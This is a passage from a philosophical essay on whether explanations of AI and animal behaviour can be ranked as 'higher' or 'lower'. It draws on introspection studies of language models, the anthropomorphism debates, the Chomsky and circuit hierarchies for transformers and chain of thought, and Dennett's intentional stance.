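Self-reports are a good test of this ranking, because a system can produce a sentence about its inner states without representing those states. If a chatbot says it is only 60 per cent sure of an answer, it may have a state that tracks how firmly it has settled on that answer. Or it may have learned that people hedge on obscure subjects, and represent only the subject. Both explanations fit the sentence, but the second needs only first-order representations.

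In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with the mechanism they traced. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. A first-order explanation is enough here, because the description was wrong about the model's own workings and the model could have produced it from what it had learned about arithmetic.

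Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence for second-order states. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. The model sometimes reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about the concept. An injection that only made related words more likely would not explain this.

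Something in the network must therefore have responded to the change in its activity and affected the report. It could be a second-order representation, which represents the injected concept as one of the model's own thoughts. It could also be a cruder detector of abnormal activity, with a separate process naming the concept. Carruthers's ranking would put the detector lower, as long as we don't count registering a disturbance as representing a mental state. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find the state that triggers the report and check whether it changes with the concept or only with the strength of the injection.

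## Does closeness to human thought make an explanation higher?

When people call one explanation of a chatbot "higher" than another, they often mean that it describes the chatbot as more like a person. By this measure, the highest explanation of the answer about Anna's keys is that the chatbot tracks what she believes, and the lowest is that it completes a familiar pattern. This ranking seems obvious because we suppose that people answer such questions by thinking about Anna's beliefs, so it is only as reliable as that supposition.

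Morgan meant the canon to resist the opposite of this measure, which favoured human-like explanations because they are often the simplest to give. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that such explanations come easily because we use our own mental life, the example we know best, to make sense of anything ambiguous. For example, when Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, the viewers described a chase, a conflict and an escape.

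### Ruling out human traits in advance

Resistance to human-like explanations can turn into a refusal to consider them, which the primatologist Frans de Waal calls anthropodenial. For example, two chimpanzees may kiss after a fight. A researcher who will only call this "mouth-to-mouth contact" has ruled out reconciliation before checking whether the pair get on better afterwards. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner quotes de Waal's argument that Darwinians have no good reason to avoid a concept merely because it comes from human behaviour. Chimpanzees and humans share ancestors, so similar behaviour may well have a shared cause.

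De Waal's argument doesn't extend to a chatbot that apologises after a quarrel, which may do so because its training text contained many human apologies. The argument therefore gives us no reason to expect remorse in a chatbot, but refusing to look for remorse would make it harder to find out whether it is there.

The psychologist Wynne argues that the study of animal minds will progress only once it gets rid of pre-scientific notions such as anthropomorphism. But even if human-like explanations are a bad place to start, it doesn't follow that we should believe an animal lacks a human trait until someone proves otherwise.

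Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, discuss anthropectomy, the mistake of denying an animal a human trait that it has. Psychologists usually take the absence of the trait as their null hypothesis, which they keep unless the data count strongly against it. They also prefer false negatives to false positives. Andrews and Huss argue that this preference cannot justify being more careful to avoid anthropomorphism than anthropectomy.

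To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 20 questions like the one about Anna, each with two possible answers, and rejects the null hypothesis only if a score as extreme as the chatbot's would be less than 2.5 per cent likely under that hypothesis.

| Null hypothesis | Scores that reject it | Chance of such a score if the null is true |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot guesses | 15 or more | 2.1% |
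| The chatbot tracks beliefs and gets 70% right | 9 or fewer | 1.7% |

If the score is from 10 to 14, the researcher keeps whichever hypothesis they started with. A chatbot that tracked beliefs with 70 per cent reliability would score below 15 in 58 per cent of such tests, so a researcher who started with the hypothesis that it was guessing would usually fail to detect that it tracked beliefs.

In *Not null enough*, Bausman and Halina (2018) argue that scientists are not justified in calling the simpler hypothesis a "null" and accepting it until someone rejects it. Guessing predicts an average of ten right answers out of 20, but the hypothesis that the chatbot completes familiar patterns makes no definite prediction, because a good enough pattern could produce all 20. A high score would therefore rule out guessing without establishing that the chatbot tracks beliefs.

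### An inflated picture of people

We can also be wrong about the human side of the comparison. Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" describes the combined errors of defining a mental capacity by human performance and exaggerating how well humans perform.

Buckner's main example is the dispute over mind reading in chimpanzees. Both sides agree that chimpanzees respond to what others can see when competing, but have largely failed to do so in tasks that require cooperation. Defenders of chimpanzee mind reading think success in competition may be enough to count as mind reading. Penn and Povinelli require an ability to represent mental states explicitly and reason about them across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that people do not use this ability "most of the time" in everyday dealings with each other, so this definition would also exclude much of ordinary human social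 life.

An unreliable response also does not show that an animal fails to represent something. A subordinate chimpanzee can be better off with an anger detector that gives many false alarms, because it may die if it overlooks a dominant chimpanzee's anger, while fleeing needlessly does it very little harm.

As a corrective, Buckner proposes a principle from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that if people and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it the same way in both. Hume complained that philosophers' theories often require more refined thought than even "children and the common people" are capable of. Buckner takes this to mean that researchers should define a capacity by what people typically do, and test people and animals under comparable conditions. In a 1996 study, chimpanzees failed a range of tests of what they knew about seeing. Other chimpanzees later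 passed some of the same tests, possibly because they had more experience working with humans.

It is less clear which people should serve as the standard. Mind reading would count as common among animals if the standard were six-month-old babies, but as uniquely human if it were twenty-year-olds. Buckner suggests using children too young to have had much learning or cultural support that an animal could not also receive, but which children qualify has to be worked out for each capacity.

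The principle also applies to the monkeys that skip difficult trials. Carruthers explained their behaviour without assuming that they think about their own uncertainty. According to Buckner, Carruthers has also conceded that similar mechanisms can explain most of the evidence for such thoughts in humans. If so, that evidence doesn't place people above the monkeys, whatever people report about their own minds.

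In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) applies the same diagnosis to critics of neural networks. One complaint is that networks need far more examples than people do. A standard collection for training image classifiers has 14 million pictures, while an infant seems to learn about a new toy from a single encounter. But human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes of play would provide 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and recordings from sleeping rats suggest that it combines them into new ones. Buckner concludes that a fair count of the infant's examples of the toy might be in the tens of thousands.

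Counting views and replays narrows the gap considerably for toys, though nobody knows exactly which ones to count. It narrows the gap less for the board game Go. The program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, could not have played more than 50,000 in a lifetime. Counting every position as an example raises both totals. Lee would have had to replay each game about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo.

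People may not think the way they suppose they do, which is the most awkward possibility for ranking explanations by their closeness to human thought. In experiments on choice blindness, people choose one of several options, and the experimenter secretly hands them a different one. Most readily explain why they picked the option they were handed. Our sense of how we answer the question about Anna could be similarly unreliable. If psychologists found that most people simply name the place where she last put the keys, that rough rule would be the most human-like explanation of the chatbot's answer and would rank above careful belief tracking.

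### Misjudged failures and successes

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, identifies two ways in which human standards distort tests of language models. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a model must lack a competence if it fails a test of it, and mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's success because the model used a strategy that people don't. *Computational Linguistics* published the article in March 2026. An earlier workshop version, *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, called the two biases Type-I and Type-II.

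Several of the article's examples concern language. To test a model's grammar, researchers can ask it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better, or they can check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often did better with the second method. Asking the model tests whether it can judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from using it.

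Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. However, only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. In one such puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person at these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without a tool for running code. But keeping track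 of an unfamiliar order could reasonably count as part of the reasoning.

In such cases, Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that do not produce its successes. This criterion prevents a model's defenders from blaming every failure on an outside obstacle, but applying it usually requires looking inside the network.

The game experiments by Sohail and colleagues show why behaviour alone may not be enough to establish what a model can do. In one game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and a computer plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points a round when prompted only for its choice. When prompted to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 27.8, about as much as the human players. The low score therefore didn't prove that the model couldn't predict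 its opponent. But the second prompt may have supplied part of the strategy by telling the model what to think about.

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate mechanistic chauvinism with addition. If a network learned a general method of adding that differs from the human one, they would still call it competent, because the method works for new numbers. They would not say this of a network that relied on a giant table of memorised sums. They judge competence by how general the method is, so an explanation can credit a network with real competence without describing it as any more human.

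One could object that we can only compare a model with humans, because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for the search, but not as a list of requirements. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) similarly questions whether language models have to reason in natural language or take tests designed for humans.

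### Learning from human writing

Human comparisons might still be especially suitable for language models, because they learn from what people write. Tracking beliefs could help a network predict that text, so training on it may make human-like mechanisms more likely.

Some of the results from Sohail and colleagues fit this idea. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, players played 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents, which reasoned to different depths. For the models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models are biased in the usual version of the game. GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than the human players. Stored passages about the game would be of limited use against an opponent that reacts. But since GPT-5 did better than people, it may not have been playing the way they do.

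Training on human writing also makes human-like output weaker evidence of a human-like mechanism. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in all kinds of situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. Until recently, no machine could do this well enough to challenge the idea. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind behind text that resembles human communication, much as people see faces in clouds. The impression can persist even when we know we are talking to a computer. Freire and colleagues add that this does not make every psychological description of an AI system wrong.

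The problem is particularly clear with Centaur, a language model made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its developers reported that fine-tuning also made its internal activity more like human brain activity. They proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reply that agreement with human choices is unsurprising in a model trained to produce it. They call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance the "ascription fallacy". They also gave other language models a description of one of the tasks, a standard experiment on learning from rewards, without fine-tuning them on it. Some of these models matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. Models without the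 fine-tuning could also reach high similarity to brain scans.

This is good evidence that Centaur's special training was not necessary for the match. It is weaker evidence against human-like mechanisms, since the other models also learned from human writing and could have acquired such mechanisms from it.

We can accept both points about human writing, because one concerns how likely a human-like mechanism is to begin with and the other concerns how much a human-like answer adds to that likelihood. The invented figures below show how this works.

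| | Trained without human writing | Trained on human writing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a human-like mechanism before the test | 1% | 20% |
| Probability of a human-like answer with that mechanism | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of a human-like answer without it | 1% | 80% |
| Probability of a human-like mechanism after the answer | 48% | 22% |

The answer raises the probability from 1 to 48 per cent in the first system, but only from 20 to 22 per cent in the second.

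### Are humans the top of the scale?

If closeness to human thought makes a process higher, no process can be higher than ours. This standard gives odd results when an AI system does better than people by unfamiliar means. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold, outperformed scientists who had spent their careers on the problem. Buckner suggests that such networks may detect patterns too intricate for people to use. Explaining AlphaFold's success by those patterns would then count as lower than crediting it with an ordinary chemist's reasoning, even though the chemist's reasoning would have produced worse predictions.

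Some of what looks like a network's error may be sensitivity to real patterns that people miss. Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers only on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make networks misclassify them, and the classifiers then did well on ordinary pictures. When the researchers instead removed the features that made networks vulnerable to such alterations, performance on ordinary pictures fell.

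An AI system that proves a theorem mathematicians had failed to prove for decades may have searched for the proof quite differently from a mathematician, even if the result looks entirely human, with a proof that people can read and a computer can check.

Someone who defends closeness to human thought as the measure could say that reasoning belongs at the top no matter who does it best, and that humans are only the most familiar example. This reply is sensible, but it no longer uses closeness to humans as the measure, so we would need an account of what makes something reasoning that applies to both people and machines.

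### Output, algorithm and architecture

A system can also resemble humans in one respect but not in another. Its output may be similar while its algorithm, the steps that produce the output, is different. Its architecture, the parts that carry out those steps and how they are connected, may also differ. Block's lookup machine converses like a person but finds its replies in a way no person could. Conversely, a network modelled closely on the brain might perform badly.

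Da Pelo and colleagues assess systems with a method called the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which separates some of these differences. They look at how closely a system's design follows the structure of natural cognition rather than just reproducing its function, how general the system is, and how well its performance matches that of people. To combine these into one distance, a researcher would have to decide how much each matters. Someone who wants to predict people's choices might care mostly about performance, while someone who wants to know how people make those choices would care more about structure.

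Most of these distances don't matter for the canon, because parameter count, output and architecture are the same for every explanation of the answer about Anna. Only the proposed algorithms can be more or less human. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend comparing algorithms, because if a competence had to run on a brain, no language model could have it, whatever the evidence.

Algorithms can be similar at one level of detail and different at another. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, notes that neural networks lack bodies, developmental histories and much of the brain's chemistry, but may still share some abstract organisation with it. A child and a chatbot might both keep a record of where Anna last saw her keys, but store and retrieve it in different ways. Da Pelo and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who points out that a model only has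 to match human behaviour if there are no restrictions on how it works, whereas only a whole human being would qualify under every possible restriction. Anyone who ranks belief tracking above pattern completion because it is more human has to choose a level between these extremes and find out what people do at that level.

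## Can formal classes of computation serve as the scale?

Computer scientists have a formal hierarchy that ranks problems by the computation they require, without reference to people, animals or evolution. For some levels, mathematicians have proved that no machine of a lower kind is sufficient. The hierarchy is related to computational simplicity, one of the nine definitions that Voudouris lists, and some researchers have proposed using it to compare animal minds. However, it ranks problems, whereas Morgan's canon is a rule for choosing between explanations of how a system solves a given problem.

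### Four kinds of machine

The best-known formal hierarchy comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. It sorts languages, meaning sets of strings of symbols, into four levels by the grammars that generate them. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others. Petersson (2005) notes that the four levels correspond exactly to four kinds of automaton, or idealised machine. These machines differ mainly in their memory.

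| Level | Automaton | Memory | A small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state automaton | A fixed number of states | Strings of As and Bs with an odd number of Bs |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | A stack, with only the top item readable | AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on |
| Context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton | A tape about as long as the input | ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on |
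| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Computer programs that eventually stop |

Two states are enough for the first language: "odd so far" and "even so far". The automaton switches between them at every B.

The second language requires keeping track of the number of As, which has no upper limit. Suppose an automaton has ten states. There are eleven numbers of As from 0 to 10, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. If those are 3 and 7, it will either accept both AAABBB and AAAAAAABBB or reject both, although only the first belongs to the language. A machine with a stack can solve this by adding a marker for each A and removing one for each B. In the third language, however, matching the Bs uses up the markers, so there is nothing left to compare the Cs with. A machine that can move back and forth along a tape can handle this by crossing off one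 A, one B and one C at a time.

For the last language, a Turing machine can run the program and accept if the program stops. If the program never stops, neither does the Turing machine. No machine can give the right answer in every case.

### From nerve nets to automata

The proposal to rank minds this way grew out of a theory about the evolution of nervous systems. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue that a few changes in how information flows through nervous systems made new kinds of cognition possible for later species. They describe five architectures. A hydra has a diffuse net of nerves with no centre. A flatworm has a brain, and signals flow mostly one way, from the senses to the muscles. In insects, signals also loop back to earlier stages (recurrence), which allows information to linger. Vertebrates have several looping systems that work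 in parallel, which Barron and colleagues call lamination. Humans can represent and change the flow of control itself.

Barron and colleagues compare these differences to the difference between a finite-state automaton and a Turing machine, which is largely in the memory available for controlling each step. In *Comparing cognition across major transitions using the hierarchy of formal automata*, Klein and Barron (2024) then proposed modelling a cognitive transition by where a system's architecture falls on the formal hierarchy. Transitions don't correspond one-to-one with levels, since the move from nerve nets to brains brings no change of class in their scheme, according to the blog essay *Sequential Structure All the Way Down*.

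This seems promising for AI systems, because a transformer can have a place on the hierarchy without having ancestors. But Barron and colleagues identify transitions with structures, and deliberately not with capacities such as imagination or language. They contrast their account with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who starts with creatures that adapt only by natural selection, then adds conditioning, internal models of the world, and finally language. Dennett's order is much closer to Morgan's, and Barron and colleagues say such schemes do not map easily onto theirs.

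They also call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that each depends on earlier ones but the later architecture isn't better. A nematode, for example, can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. A defender of the canon can accept this, since "lower" doesn't have to mean "worse".

Their explanation of why transitions happen is more troubling. They suggest that recurrence spread because reusing neurons takes less energy than adding layers, and that it may have given a lineage no new abilities at first. Morgan's argument, as Clatterbuck and Sober reconstruct it, assumes that a higher faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. But if a higher architecture can evolve because it does the old tasks with less energy, an animal that only ever does those tasks may still have it.

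### Seven grammars in twelve letters

In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) tested whether such architectures make a difference in artificial networks. They used seven classes of grammar, five of which subdivide the regular level. For each grammar, they generated 500 grammatical and 500 ungrammatical 12-letter strings from a six-letter alphabet. They trained networks on most of the strings and tested them on the rest.

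Feed-forward networks received the whole string at once, while recurrent networks read it through a moving window of 1 to 12 letters, updating an internal state at each step. Gated networks are recurrent networks that also learn how much of the earlier state to keep, which makes them easier to train. The networks had 32 to 512 neurons in one to three layers. The scores below are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for such differences.

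| Class, from lowest to highest | What makes a string grammatical | Feed-forward | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly local | It contains only permitted short sequences | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Locally testable | It also contains certain required sequences | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Threshold testable | It contains them a limited number of times | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Threshold testable with order | It contains them in a particular order | 92.7% | 93.4% |
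| Monadic second-order | It repeats a sequence an even number of times, or a multiple of three | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| Context-free | Letters in the first half match letters in the second | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| Context-sensitive | Letters match across three thirds | 92.8% | 96.5% |

Gated networks did best in every class. Their lead over feed-forward networks was 2.8 to 3.7 percentage points in the three highest classes and at most 2 points in the others, which supports the idea that recurrence matters more for formally harder problems. But recurrent networks without gates did worse than feed-forward ones on most of the grammars. Voudouris and colleagues also imitated lamination by splitting layers into separate channels. This gave no overall advantage, though they suggest that a benefit might appear on different tasks.

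The scores also don't follow the hierarchy. Both kinds of network in the table did worst on the monadic second-order grammars, the fifth of the seven classes, and gated networks did better on the context-sensitive grammars than on any class except the lowest. One of the difficult grammars accepts "abcabcabcabc", which has four repetitions, and rejects "abcdabcdabcd", which has three. Voudouris and colleagues think 12 letters may be too few for the networks to identify such cycles reliably.

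A fixed string length makes the top class easier to recognize. In the context-sensitive strings, the first letter limits which letters can appear in fifth place, and the fifth limits the ninth. A network with a five-letter window can compare the first and last letters in the window, and the window's eight positions cover every pair that matters. The network doesn't have to count, so a finite-state automaton could do the same. There are only 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, strings of 12 letters from this alphabet, and a finite-state automaton could in principle store whether each one belongs to the language. A language can require more than a finite-state automaton only if its strings can be arbitrarily long.

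The hierarchy is also a poor guide to what people find difficult. *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy* (2011) points out that people quickly lose track of strings such as "people people people left left left", a typical context-free pattern. (The shorter "people people left left" means that people whom other people left also left.) Repetitions of "ding dong", a typical regular pattern, are so easy that following them doesn't show that someone can handle regular languages in general.

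### Circuits instead of grammars

The Chomsky hierarchy suits machines that read one symbol at a time and update their state, as recurrent networks do. A transformer processes all input positions together and passes them through a fixed number of blocks. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore prefer to compare transformers with circuits in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

A circuit is a set of simple gates connected without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length, so solving a problem for all lengths requires a family of circuits.

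The most important class for transformers is TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. The gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and each gate except NOT can take any number of inputs. Removing the majority gates gives a strictly smaller class, AC⁰.

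Circuit classes can reverse the order of the Chomsky hierarchy. The context-sensitive language ABC, AABBCC and so on has at most one string of any given length, so a very shallow circuit can recognize it by checking every position at once. This puts the language in AC⁰. But mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a string has an odd number of Bs, although a finite-state automaton can do this with two states. Anyone who uses formal classes as the scale therefore has to say which hierarchy they mean.

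TC⁰ circuits can tell whether a count is odd or even, but some regular problems are probably too hard for them. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone gives a long list of swaps, such as "first and fourth" and "second and third". A finite-state automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the cups, can track the swaps. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ circuits cannot do this for lists of every length.

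Transformers that answer without a chain of thought are also limited to TC⁰, under three main assumptions: the number of blocks is fixed, the number of attention heads is fixed, and the precision of the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so that going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles the number of bits. If the precision doesn't grow at all, the limit falls to AC⁰, because the network can't spread its attention evenly over longer and longer inputs. In both cases, transformers can compute essentially everything within the limit if their internal vectors can get longer as the input does.

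### What written steps add

A chain of thought lets a transformer use the result of one pass as input for the next. In the cups example, it can write down the new arrangement after each swap. Each pass then only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, which takes a fixed number of blocks however long the list is. A network with suitable parameters could therefore use writing to follow a list too long for it to follow in a single pass.

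Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much the writing adds, again assuming precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. Some results are for ordinary attention, and others for an idealised version that gives equal weight to the highest-scoring positions and none to the rest.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Either |
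| A multiple of log n | Only problems in TC⁰ | Ordinary |
| A multiple of n | Only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about n² steps | Idealised |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time | Idealised |
| No limit | Anything that a Turing machine can solve | Ordinary |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some power of n. To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes a token for each of the machine's steps, recording its state, the symbol it wrote on the tape and which way it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs the part it needs. It adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

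Most researchers believe that polynomial time includes far more than TC⁰, but whether the two classes differ was still an open problem in August 2026. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that additional written steps do add power once there are at least n of them. Let CoT(r(n)) be the class of problems that transformers can solve with at most a constant multiple of r(n) written steps. For any ε greater than 0,

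CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the second class contains everything in the first and more. For example, transformers can solve some problems in n^1.01 steps that they cannot solve in any fixed multiple of n steps. The theorem assumes idealised attention, logarithmic precision and a well-behaved function r. The case of fewer than n steps remains open.

The proof starts from a larger gap, between t and t⁹ written steps. A Turing machine can imitate a transformer's t written steps in at most about t³ of its own, and a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with about t written steps. Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, so transformers can solve more with t⁹ written steps than with t. Le and colleagues narrow this gap by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the length of the input.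 If transformers could solve no more problems with n^1.01 written steps than with n, padding would imply the same for n^1.02, then n^1.04, n^1.08 and so on, eventually contradicting the larger gap.

The theorem can't rank two actual chains of thought by their length, even though its scale seems very fine. In the example, a transformer that writes 2n steps for an input of n tokens belongs to the lower class, but it writes more than n^1.01 steps until the input is about 10³⁰ tokens long.

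Hidden reasoning complicates the order. A looped transformer feeds the lists of numbers it produces back in as input, without writing any text in between. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that loops suit work that can be done in parallel. For example, a knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. A model reasoning in written steps would work out the results one match at a time, while a large enough looped network could work out a whole round in each loop.

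Xu and Sato show that, for some numbers of steps and under standard assumptions, loops can solve problems that the same number of written steps cannot. But a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so written steps can sample approximately from some probability distributions that loops without randomness cannot. Neither kind of reasoning is higher than the other on every task. Xu and Sato also allow the network to change and grow with input length, so their comparison is about what is possible in principle.

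### The same weights in a different class

If a formal class determined how high a process is, a user could lower a chatbot's faculties by telling it to answer in one word, because it could no longer write intermediate steps. Its parameters would not change. People can also solve problems with pencil and paper that they can't solve in their heads. One could say that the paper gives them a higher faculty, but we usually say that it gives them more memory. The canon is about the processes inside the network, and the formal class describes the network together with its scratchpad.

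Real systems are also finite. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a maximum input length. Only finitely many texts fit within that limit, so a finite-state automaton with an enormous number of states could reproduce a chatbot's responses to all of them. Strictly speaking, every real chatbot, laptop and brain is therefore at the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy.

A defender can reply that treating a laptop as a Turing machine is still useful, because the same program would keep working if we added more memory. Similarly, we can ask whether a network's method would keep working on longer inputs. This use of the classes is sensible and explains why a huge table of answers is a bad model of a general method. But the question about Anna's keys is only a few dozen words long, and formal classes don't describe how a network handles one short input.

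A design's formal class also doesn't determine what a trained model does. TC⁰ is an upper bound on what the design can compute under any parameter setting, including settings that training would never find. The networks in the grammar experiment could have learned to compare letters within a window, whatever class their grammar belonged to. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

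A ceiling can still rule out some explanations. If a transformer with 100 blocks has to answer immediately after reading 10,000 cup swaps, it can't be working through them one per block. If it answers correctly, it must be combining swaps in parallel or using a shortcut. This is evidence about the mechanism, but not a general reason to prefer lower explanations.

### Problems and faculties

Formal classes work best as a scale when rival explanations posit different amounts of memory. For example, long stories about Anna might contain only two kinds of event. Anna enters or leaves the room, or Ben moves the keys between the drawer and the coat pocket. A finite-state automaton needs six states to predict where Anna will look. Two are for when she is in the room, one for each place the keys could be. The other four are for when she is out, because the automaton has to track both where the keys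 are and where she last saw them.

An automaton that only checks for familiar short sequences of events is strictly local. It would fail on some of these stories, because whether Anna is in the room depends on whether she has gone through the door an odd or even number of times. So the hierarchy puts this kind of pattern completion below tracking, as a sceptic would expect. But the hierarchy can't distinguish a record of where Anna last saw the keys from a representation of what she believes, because both explanations use the same six states and differ only in what the states are said to represent.

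A system's membership in a high computational class doesn't imply that it has a mind. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* applies automata to plants and finds that modelling the Venus flytrap requires a threshold-testable automaton, because the plant can count to a limited extent. According to the article, this result encourages a cognitive explanation but doesn't guarantee one.

A faculty such as memory or planning also covers problems from many different classes. Any of these machines can easily remember the last word someone said, but remembering a list of any length and checking whether someone repeats it backwards requires a stack. Planning can mean choosing between two short routes, which takes only a few states, or finding a way through any road network, which may be too hard for TC⁰. Memory as a whole is therefore not lower than planning, although a particular memory problem may be lower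 than a particular planning problem.

Whether the Chomsky hierarchy ranks the two models of a food-hiding jay differently depends on how we idealise them. The Plastic Caching Model stores only current preferences and what is in each tray, so it has a fixed number of states if we round its numbers. The Planning-By-Replay Model keeps a list of past visits. If that list can grow without limit, no finite-state automaton can store it, and replay is the higher process. If the jay can remember only a thousand visits, both models are finite-state automata, and the hierarchy puts them on the same level.

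## Is "it wants to win" a simpler explanation than the circuitry?

An explanation can also count as simple because it predicts a lot from very little. By that standard, "it wants to win" is a simpler explanation of a chess program's moves than a full account of its circuitry, even though it credits the program with a desire. Sceptics usually consider the circuitry account simpler because it mentions no mental states.

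### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we work from the system's physical state and the laws of physics. For a chess computer, this means following the voltages in its chips. In the design stance, we assume that the system works as designed and follow its program step by step. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. We assume that the chess program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, so if its opponent leaves a queen undefended, we predict that the program will probably take it.

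Treating a program as if it wants to win can shorten the record of its moves, as some invented figures show. Suppose the program has 32 legal moves at each turn and carries out ten billion instructions before choosing one. Someone who cannot predict the moves needs five bits to record each one, or 200 bits for 40 moves. An observer who asks what a player trying to win would do might pick out four likely moves each turn, and find that the program plays one of them 80 per cent of the time. Recording a move then takes about 3.3 bits on average, and all 40 take about 131. A full trace of the instructions would predict every move exactly, but writing it down would take many billions of bits.

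The program's code is much shorter than the trace and also determines every move, but we would have to run it to find out what it plays. The intentional description is short and quick to use, partly because the observer already knows what good chess moves look like and what it means to want something. A person who had never seen chess would learn very little from hearing that the program wants to win.

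### Patterns that save bits

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a description that compresses data in this way captures something real. His example is a picture of black and white stripes in which a computer has flipped some of the dots at random. If the picture has 900 dots, listing them one by one takes 900 bits. If the computer flipped a tenth of them, we can describe the stripes in a few words and record the exceptions in about 422 bits. If it flipped a quarter, the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the stripes are fainter but still there. If it flipped half, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so no pattern remains.

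By the same test, "it wants to win" describes a real pattern in the chess program's moves. It saves about 69 bits a game in describing them, which soon exceeds the bits needed to state it. The pattern also holds for programs with different code and hardware, which a trace of one computer doesn't cover.

An instrumentalist, who judges theories only by their usefulness, can accept all of this and still deny that the program wants anything. Sailors can navigate by imagining that the stars sit on a sphere turning around the Earth. The sphere doesn't exist, but the Earth's rotation produces a real pattern in how the stars seem to move. Similarly, the saving in bits shows that something makes the program play winning moves, but not that this cause is a desire. Freire and colleagues make the same point about language models and add that claims about what a model really intends need independent support.

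Dennett's view lies between these positions. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that Dennett contrasted his view with the "industrial strength Realism" of the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor thought that everyday psychology predicts people's behavior so well because beliefs and desires are distinct structures in their brains. For Dennett, roughly speaking, a system that shows the pattern reliably enough has the desire, however it is built inside. Much of the dispute is therefore about what we are claiming when we say that a system "wants" something.

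### "It's just matrix multiplication"

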